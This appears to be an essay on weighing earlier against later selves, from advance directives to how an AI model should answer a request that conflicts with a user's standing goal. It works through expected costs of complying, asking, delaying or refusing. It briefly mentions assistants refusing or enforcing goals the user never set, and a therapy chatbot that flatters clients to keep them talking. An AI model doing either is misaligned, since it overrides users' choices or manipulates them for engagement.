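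Schelling was wary of assuming that the self who plans ahead is always the real one. In one of his examples, a woman asks her obstetrician to withhold anaesthetic during labour, whatever she says at the time. She may be grateful afterwards. But she isn't in pain when she gives the instruction or when she is grateful for it, so her agreement at those two times doesn't prove that she is wrong to want anaesthetic during labour. This doubt applies less to Ulysses, because what he wants when he hears the Sirens would kill him.

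### Margo's directive

An advance directive states what medical treatment a person should receive if they can no longer decide for themselves. The most discussed example concerns Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Andrew Firlik met as a medical student. *Advance Directives* (Carter, 2022) reports that Margo painted the same picture every day and read a mystery novel in no apparent order, and that Firlik thought her one of the happiest people he had ever known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that before her illness she had signed a directive refusing lifesaving treatment if she developed dementia. Suppose she now catches pneumonia that antibiotics would cure.

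Dworkin argued that doctors should follow the directive. His argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of interest. People have *experiential interests* in enjoying themselves and avoiding pain or boredom. They also have *critical interests* in what they think makes their life good, such as raising a child well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* illustrates the difference with a sailor who wants his boat preserved. Preserving it can still serve that interest after he dies, but nobody can serve a person's past interest in playing with dolls once that person no longer enjoys them.

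Margo enjoys her days, so her experiential interests favour the antibiotics. But she can no longer judge what would make her life as a whole better or worse. Dworkin concluded that her earlier opinion on this still defines her critical interests, and that these matter more than her experiential ones. In his view, if she thought that years of dementia would spoil her life, prolonging her life is bad for her even if she is content.

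Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, argues from autonomy that a competent person's plans for their own dementia should stand even if the later patient wants something different. He says we respect people's decisions so that they can shape their lives according to their own values, and planning for dementia is part of this. He rejects the idea that we do so because people are the best judges of their own interests, since we also respect decisions that people know are bad for them.

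Dworkin tests this with a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later asks for one. If he is competent when he pleads for blood, doctors should give it to him, even if they are sure he will be appalled tomorrow. If an accident has left him deranged, they should refuse, because he can no longer make a decision that would cancel the first. Dworkin's rule favours the latest competent decision, so the middle-aged Russian would count as having validly changed his mind. Dworkin admits that the rule has "austere consequences". Under it, a patient with dementia who begs to live could die because of a document they signed years before. Saving them would violate their autonomy, though there might be other reasons to do it.

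Rebecca Dresser, a law professor and Dworkin's best-known critic, argues in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018) that people who write directives often don't know what they are refusing. They tend to overestimate how much illness or injury will reduce their well-being, and patients with dementia often adapt to a life they would once have rejected. By then, many have forgotten the values behind the directive. She concludes that doctors and families should consider how each option would affect the patient now, and that the law should limit the power of directives to override the patient's current interests.

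The point about bad forecasts is strong when a directive expresses a fear of being miserable. It is weaker if Margo expected to be happy and still thought such a life would be degrading, because then her forecast was correct. In that case, Dresser has to rely on the claim that the present patient's interests come first.

In a 1986 article, Dresser gave two arguments for this claim, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. The first is that a decision made today can affect only the present and future, so satisfying interests the patient no longer has achieves nothing. Dworkin's distinction partly answers this, since a critical interest can be satisfied late, like the sailor's. The second is that severe dementia may break so many psychological connections that the patient is a different person from the one who signed. Parfit used this idea to defend the young Russian's authority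 over his later self, but in Margo's case it is a reason to deny the earlier self any authority. Dworkin accepts that much of his case would collapse if the patient were a different person, but believes that identity survives even the most serious dementia.

Agnieszka Jaworska's reply doesn't depend on personal identity. Many people with Alzheimer's disease can't plan or follow a complicated argument but still value things, such as their family or helping others. She thinks the ability to value things is enough to give their current interests authority, even if they need help to act on them. Carter adds that Dworkin asks too much when he ties authenticity to a coherent life story, since illness and chance disrupt most people's stories. Carter would overrule the directive when a painless treatment would save the patient's life.

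The case for treating Margo seems stronger. As Jaworska argues, a period of dementia can do only limited damage to the story of an otherwise successful life, whereas the present Margo would lose everything she has without the antibiotics. But if the treatment were painful and she resisted it, her present interests might support following the directive.

### When the choice creates the judge

Margo's illness changed her without her consent. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) considers people who choose to change. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches someone what they could not have learned otherwise and changes what they care about most. One example is an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say it is wonderful, but their preferences may have changed when they became vampires. Having a child can be similar, because someone who has never been a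 parent may be unable to imagine what it will be like and can't assume that their present tastes will survive it.

This is a problem for the usual theory of rational choice, in which people should estimate how likely each outcome is and how much they would value it. Paul suggests asking instead whether one wants to discover what the new life is like and who one will become. One reply is to treat the unknown value as another uncertainty. If someone thinks there is a 60% chance that parenthood would be worth 9 to them and a 40% chance that it would be worth 3, its expected value is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.6. But the calculation leaves open whether those values should come from the present self or the future parent.

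Relying on the preferences a person will have as a parent can give the wrong answer. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Deborah, who has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around 40. If she waits three months, there will be no such risk, but she will have a different child. Once she has bonded with either child, she will prefer that child to any other she might have had. So she can predict that she would be glad she conceived now, yet she clearly has reason to wait.

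Other choices produce regret whatever the person does. Pettigrew's Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise and she will think the book too poor to have been worth the effort. If she doesn't, she will keep her current standards and wish she had. In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) discusses someone who would prefer to be single if they married and to be married if they stayed single. He concludes that how a person would have felt about a life they never led is irrelevant to what they should do. On this view, the unmarried person's longing for marriage is not evidence in its favour, because they would no longer have that longing once married.

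### Averaging the selves

Pettigrew, who struggled for years over whether to adopt a child, proposes to treat a person as a collective of different selves with different values. The decision should then depend on a weighted average of how much each past, present and future self values an option:

value = w(past) × u(past) + w(present) × u(present) + w(future) × u(future)

Here each *u* is the option's utility to one self, or how much that self values it, and the weights *w* add up to 1. In his project summary for the University of Bristol, Pettigrew compares this to combining the judgments of several climate scientists into a single estimate of future sea level.

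Suppose someone must choose between two jobs and, for now, gives no weight to past selves:

| Job | Value to present self | Value to future self | Average with equal weights | Average with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 2 | 5 | 6.2 |
| Second | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With equal weights, the jobs tie. The first job wins if the present self's weight is above 0.5, and the second wins if it is below 0.5. With a weight of 0.7, for example, the first job scores 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2.

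Past selves can change the result too. If a past self valued the first job at 1 and the second at 9, and the weights were 0.2 for the past, 0.5 for the present and 0.3 for the future, the first job would score 4.8 and the second 5.8. Someone who thinks that Parfit has no reason to write poems would give the past a weight of zero.

The method can also handle choices that create different future selves, by scoring each option according to its worth to the selves who would live with it. Pettigrew's Aneri is choosing between working in conservation and joining the police. Police work would frustrate her now, but it would probably make her value conformity more, and she would then find it very slightly more satisfying than she would find conservation with her present values. Suppose conservation is worth 7 to her now and later, while police work is worth 3 to her now and 7.5 to the officer she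 would become. If her present and future selves get equal weight, conservation scores 7 and police work scores 5.25. She should join the police only if her present self gets less than about 0.11 of the total weight.

The numbers are harder to justify than this suggests, because the two selves may not use the same scale. If the future self in the first example reported every value twice as high, the first job would be worth 4 to that self and the second 10. With equal weights, the second job would then win 7.5 to 6, although nothing about the person's life had changed. One remedy is to rescale each self's values so that the worst option scores 0 and the best scores 1. But with only two options, this discards how strongly each self feels. A future self who barely prefers the second job would count as much as one who would be miserable in the first.

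Fixed weights can also make a person's plans unstable. Suppose whichever self is making the decision always gets the 0.7 weight. The person takes the first job today, at 6.2 to 5. Once their values have changed, their later self scores that job at 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.8 and would pay to switch to the second job, which still scores 5. Knowing this, today's self might pay to make switching impossible, as the young Russian tried to do. Pettigrew argues that being open to such losses doesn't make someone irrational. The person could avoid them by permanently giving the 0.7 to the self who took the job, but then someone of 60 would have to keep deferring to the values they had at 25.

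No way of weighting a person's earlier and later selves is obviously neutral. Weighting each self by how long it lasts would favour the future self over the present one in most decisions young people make. Weighting future selves by how closely they are connected to the present one would fit Parfit's view of identity, but a future self would then count least when a choice changes the person most, as becoming a parent might.

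A single set of weights also treats a change of taste and a change of moral outlook alike. Someone moving to a bigoted town might expect to absorb its prejudices. If they give their future self a weight of 0.3, those prejudices would affect how they should live now, even though they currently find such views contemptible. They could reduce the weight for changes caused by social pressure and raise it for those caused by learning, but then they would have to judge which changes are improvements before calculating the average.

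## What to do when a request conflicts with a person's standing goal

Philosophers haven't agreed on how to weigh an earlier self against a later one, but Alice's assistant still has to respond when she asks for fast food. It can place the order, place it with a reminder about her diet, ask whether she has changed her mind, make her wait, or refuse because she earlier told it to.

| Option | What favours it | A company that might prefer it |
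|---|---|---|
| Comply | Low stakes, or good evidence of a real change | A delivery service that earns commission |
| Comply with a reminder | She may have forgotten the goal | A service that wants the sale but fears complaints |
| Ask | Mixed evidence, and a person calm enough to answer | A platform that counts messages as success |
| Delay | A strong feeling that will probably fade, and an action that is hard to undo | An app that can show adverts during the wait |
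| Refuse | Serious or permanent harm, and a rule the person wrote | A firm that sells diet plans |

### What each mistake would cost

Suppose that refusing Alice after a real change of mind costs 8, because the assistant would be overruling an adult about her own dinner. Placing the order during a lapse costs 4, and stopping to ask costs 1.5. Correct decisions cost nothing. If *p* is the probability that she has really changed her mind, the expected costs are:

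comply = 4 × (1 − p)

refuse = 8 × p

ask = 1.5

In the earlier calculation, one request put *p* at 25%, and requests on three separate days put it at 75%.

| Chance of a real change | Comply | Refuse | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |

The assistant should ask after the first and second requests and place the order after the third. With these costs, it should refuse only if *p* is below about 19%, and comply without asking only if *p* is above 62.5%.

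Higher stakes can change the answer even when the evidence is the same. Suppose a recovering gambler who told an assistant to block payments to betting sites now asks it to allow one. If refusing after a real change of mind does 4 units of harm and allowing a lapse does 8, then with a 25% chance that the change is real, the expected harm is 1 from refusing, 1.5 from asking and 6 from complying. Allowing a lapse is worse partly because the gambler may never get the money back.

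The figure for asking assumes that Alice's answer is always right, but a craving can distort what she says at dinner time. If she answers wrongly in half of all lapses, the expected loss from asking at 25% is 1.5 + 0.75 × 0.5 × 4 = 3, which is higher than the loss from refusing. Asking is better than refusing only if she answers wrongly in fewer than one in six lapses.

Reminders and delays can prevent some lapses with less burden than refusing. If a one-line reminder adds a loss of 0.1 and stops a quarter of lapses, then at a 75% chance that Alice's change of mind is real, placing the order with a reminder has an expected loss of 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.75 × 4 = 0.85, slightly less than placing it without one. If a 20-minute wait adds a loss of 0.5 and ends half of all lapses, then at a 25% chance the expected loss is 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.5 × 4 = 2. That is the same as refusing, but Alice still gets her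 dinner if her change of mind is real. Delay suits angry messages even better, since most of them can wait until morning and the sender can't take them back.

### Asking too often

Asking a question may be worthwhile once but not every night. If annoyance raises the penalty for each further question in a week by 50%, the second has a penalty of 2.25 and the third about 3.4. With *p* still at 25%, even the second question has a higher penalty than refusing.

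People also stop reading questions they see constantly. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, warns that repeated requests to confirm trivial actions could teach users to approve everything automatically. Once Alice approves automatically, the questions waste her time and her answers give the assistant no information.

The assistant can avoid most of these questions by asking whether she wants to drop the diet rule or make an exception tonight. If her answer settles the next 20 requests, the burden of asking averages 0.075 per request. The question also gives her an option missing from the calculation, which is to have a burger and stay on the diet.

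### Who wrote the rule and how to cancel it

Refusing is easiest to justify when the person wrote the rule, meant it for this situation and said how to cancel it. Alice did the first two. If an assistant had instead started blocking burgers because it noticed 300 days of salads, none of these conditions would hold. A rule from her employer or insurer would need some other justification, because it wouldn't be her goal.

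Alice never said what would count as a real change of mind, but the assistant could have asked when she gave the instruction. She might have decided, for example, that she could cancel the rule at any time but the cancellation would take effect the next day.

The delay could work because of present bias. In the earlier example, fast food was worth +1.6 to Alice on the evening itself but −1.4 in advance. If she is only tempted, she won't want to cancel tomorrow's rule. If her doctor has told her that the harm is now only 6 instead of 12, tomorrow's meal is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.7 × 6 = +2.8, so she cancels. The assistant can therefore tell the two cases apart without guessing, and if Alice has really changed her mind, she waits one evening. The delay works less well if she is hungry and assumes she will be just as hungry tomorrow, or if a stressful month keeps her tempted.

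Signs of impairment can justify a longer wait. If a user who is obviously drunk asks an assistant to transfer all their savings, the assistant can reasonably hold the transfer until morning, even if the user never set a rule about it. Advance directives deal with people who may never recover the ability to decide, but Alice is only hungry. The evidence of impairment also has to come from something other than the request, because if the assistant treats wanting a burger as proof that she isn't thinking clearly, nothing she says can cancel her rule.

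### Limits and delays people choose for themselves

There is good evidence that people will use mild restrictions on themselves. In the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, daily limits that people set for each app cut their use by 16%. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023) studied a delay in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*. The app makes people pause before opening apps they have chosen, such as Instagram, and then offers to close them. Over six weeks, 280 users gave up on 36% of their attempts to open those apps. By the end, they were trying to open them 37% less often than in the first week. One limitation is that Riedel developed the app. Another is that the users had chosen to install it, so the figures show what a delay may do for people who want one.

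Harsher commitments are less popular. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Giné, Karlan and Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% signed up. Even so, smokers offered the account were three percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who weren't.

Save More Tomorrow, a retirement savings scheme, asks people to commit now to saving more later. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) describes its first trial, in which a company offered 315 employees a meeting with a financial consultant and 286 were interested. Of those who met the consultant, 28% agreed to save more immediately, 56% agreed to start at their next pay rise, and 16% did neither. The consultant had found that people who heard the software's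 full recommendation tended to do nothing, and so usually suggested an increase of no more than five percentage points of pay.

Twice as many people agreed to start later as agreed to start at once, which is what present bias predicts. But the figures don't show whether saving more was good for them. Ludwig and colleagues point out that someone might save more by running up credit card debt or visiting their ageing parents less often. A person who sets a limit can consider such things, if they think of them.

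### Defending a goal on a feed

Most feeds give people few ways to state a rule like Alice's, so users have to defend their goals by choosing what to open and what to ignore. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* works out how far ahead they must plan for this to be worthwhile. It adapts the two-system model by Kleinberg and colleagues so that system 2 decides whether to accept each recommendation and the impulsive system 1 determines how long the person then stays. The algorithm learns from what people accept and chooses recommendations to maximise the time they spend.

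In one of the paper's examples, a user wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. The singer keeps the user listening for longer, so the algorithm recommends the singer. Suppose that each calm recommendation is worth 5 to the user and each recommendation of the singer is worth 4. Turning the singer down costs the user 4 now. Once the algorithm has learned from this, the user gains 1 on every later recommendation. It takes four of these to make up the loss, so refusing is worthwhile only for a user who plans over more than five recommendations, counting the present one:

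planning horizon > value of calm music / (value of calm music − value of singer)

This condition applies when the users who share the goal are too few to change what the algorithm offers by default. If the singer were worth 4.5, the user would have to plan over more than ten recommendations. Steering the algorithm therefore takes the most foresight when the tempting option is almost as good as the preferred one. Users who don't look far enough ahead keep accepting the singer, and the algorithm keeps recommending whatever holds their attention longest.

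A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, can shorten the horizon. The algorithm can infer what the user wants from the click, so the user no longer has to turn down every song by the singer. In the model, how often the user can still accept the singer depends on the relative listening times. Suppose the user listens to calm music for 80% as long as to the singer, and a click lowers the user's payoff by 0.2. The user can then accept the singer almost 80% of the time, which is worth about 3.2. The immediate loss falls to 4 − 3.2 + 0.2 = 1, and the horizon falls from five recommendations to two.

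The click helps less with very absorbing content. If calm music held the user for only a fifth as long as the singer, the immediate loss would be 4 − 0.8 + 0.2 = 3.4, and the horizon would still be 4.4. These results also assume that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves and that users know what everything is worth to them. But the practical suggestion is easy to try. The signal should probably apply only to the current session, since the same user may want to hear the singer in the evening.

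Chatbots can create the same problem. The paper mentions a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by affirming what they feel, which may delay their progress. If a client could correct this only by ending conversations early, they might have to plan over weeks of therapy. Saying "challenge me more" at the start would be much easier, as long as the chatbot didn't gradually return to whatever keeps the client talking.

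### Helping people reflect

An assistant can also help Alice make up her mind. Ludwig and colleagues think algorithms should bring people closer to *reflective equilibrium*, a term they adapt from the philosopher John Rawls. They use it to mean the choice someone would make after carefully considering all the information available at the time. An algorithm can do some of that thinking for the person.

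Nagaraj (2025), in *A comment on “Algorithms as a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium”*, describes three ways to help people understand their own preferences:

- *Urging reflection* means prompting someone to stop and think. The assistant might remind Alice of her instruction and ask whether it still applies.
- *Assisting reflection* means working through the decision with her, as a coach or therapist would. The assistant might ask what she wanted from the diet and whether a less strict one would do.
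- *Enabling retrospection* means helping her learn from earlier decisions. It might show her what she ordered last month and what she said about it the next day.

Alice's later feelings about her orders are particularly useful because they could show whether she has reconsidered the diet or slipped into a habit. More requests for fast food would fit either explanation. If she regretted eight of her last ten orders, she probably still wants to follow the diet, but if she regretted none, she may want to drop it.

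The chapter focuses on explaining options, supplying missing information and pointing out psychological traps. Some apparent lapses are due to confusion. For example, 47% of people in New York City who received a summons for a low-level offence failed to appear in court, and a clearer form cut that rate by seven percentage points. Threatening those people with arrest would have been the wrong response if they hadn't understood where to go.

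To check whether an assistant has helped, Ludwig and colleagues suggest showing a small random sample of users different framings and advice. If a user's choice doesn't change, it is more likely to be the one they would make on reflection. Nagaraj replies that a choice can pass this test and still look wrong decades later. Ludwig and colleagues exclude later regret by definition, since they look only for the best choice given the information available at the time. That is a fair way to judge an assistant, which can't know the future, but it doesn't help someone decide how much weight to give what they will want at 70.

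Nagaraj also argues that people value decisions more, and regret them less, when they feel the decisions are their own. So if an assistant talks Alice out of a burger, she may eat a better dinner but become less committed to her diet. Nagaraj tested one of the aids on two simulated car buyers, one of which was designed to be tempted by a luxury model. General advice to be practical didn't help that buyer, but reminding it to consult its own values after it had chosen did. Both buyers were AI agents, so the test provides little evidence about people.

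### The rules OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* ranks instructions by their source, with OpenAI's rules first, then those of the *developer* (the business that builds a product on the model), then the user's. When two instructions from the same level conflict, the later one overrides the earlier one. Read literally, Alice's order for fast food cancels her instruction to refuse it. The model may politely push back if a request seems to go against her interests, "while remaining respectful of the user's final decisions". It should also ask before taking any potentially costly action that doesn't fit what it believes she wants. The model would probably ask Alice about the order or remind her of her earlier instruction, then order the food.

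The same document tells the model to help with users' long-term goals, but only in ways their instructions call for. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* explains that the company wants models to follow this chain of command because it values "human autonomy and intellectual freedom". Users can't override a few protections. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), one of these, a section added in October 2025, discourages behaviour that could make people isolated or emotionally reliant on the assistant.

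The latest version of OpenAI's Model Spec, published in October 2026, puts more emphasis on understanding people. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the rules around five values, including human agency and faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A new subsection covers how memories and other context should inform the model's view of what people intend and prefer. This makes a remembered instruction seem more like evidence of what Alice wants than an order still in force.

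Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the Model Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what the model should do in difficult cases. Alice's request is a difficult case, since respecting her agency could mean following either of her messages.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, says Claude should give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. It accepts forms of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". For instance, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but this changes if they have said they want to improve their skills. A standing goal can therefore affect how Claude should answer a later request that doesn't mention it. The constitution also recognises people's right to make decisions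 about their own lives, and says Claude can voice concerns about a request but should generally respect the user's wishes.

The two companies would probably treat Alice much the same. The difference is clearer for a student who once asked an assistant to help them learn to program and now just wants the answer. Anthropic's text gives Claude a specific reason to bring up the earlier goal, while OpenAI's 2025 rule about later messages favours giving the answer, though the student can insist in either case.

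### Paternalism and commercial interest

Some economists would let an assistant discount a request like Alice's. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Sunstein, 2020) proposes that regulators should normally respect people's choices about their own lives, but only if those choices are adequately informed and sufficiently free from bias. Sunstein also holds that people should be better off by their own judgment. Together, these standards would allow the assistant to question a burger order at eight in the evening, but would give it much less reason to object if Alice calmly cancelled the diet at noon.

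Sugden objects that someone has to decide which choices are biased, and that person's idea of a sensible life will influence the decision. Liscow and Markovits, in *Democratizing Behavioral Economics*, add that the experts who design such policies are unrepresentative of the public in their backgrounds and political views. The same could easily be true of the small teams that set the defaults for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

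In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden proposes giving people more opportunities to get whatever they turn out to want, without judging which of their preferences are the true ones. By this standard, a tool that lets Alice set a rule and a button that cancels the rule are both useful, because each gives her another option. A refusal she can't cancel takes an option away, even if she asked for the refusal.

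An assistant that infers a health goal from Alice's shopping and then enforces it is open to a strong charge of paternalism. The charge is weaker if Alice wrote the rule herself, because the assistant then needs only a record of what she asked for, not a theory of her true self. Always obeying the latest request isn't neutral either. Ludwig and colleagues repeat a point from Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler that every way of presenting a choice influences it. An assistant that lists burgers first affects what Alice orders, and one that ignores her rule favors what she wants in the evening over what she asked for earlier.

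A one-day cancellation period would satisfy much of what both sides want. Alice decides in advance how much protection she needs, and nobody has to certify that she is thinking clearly before she can remove it. Sugden could still object to the lost evening, but the objection would be minor if Alice had chosen the period herself and could shorten it.

The company's interests may matter more in practice than either theory. OpenAI's 2025 rules forbid its models from pursuing revenue for OpenAI or other providers of language models, but they rank developers above users. A delivery company that built its ordering assistant on such a model could therefore tell it to promote burgers, and that instruction would take priority over Alice's. Competition also gives companies a reason to grant the request, because a customer refused by one app can quickly order from another.

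A company can also exploit a standing goal. A fitness service might treat a customer's attempt to cancel as a lapse and respond with reminders, questions and a waiting period. The same tools could help Alice keep to her diet, but here they protect the company's income. The best test of a company's motives is whether it follows instructions that cost it money, such as a user's request to be told to log off after half an hour.
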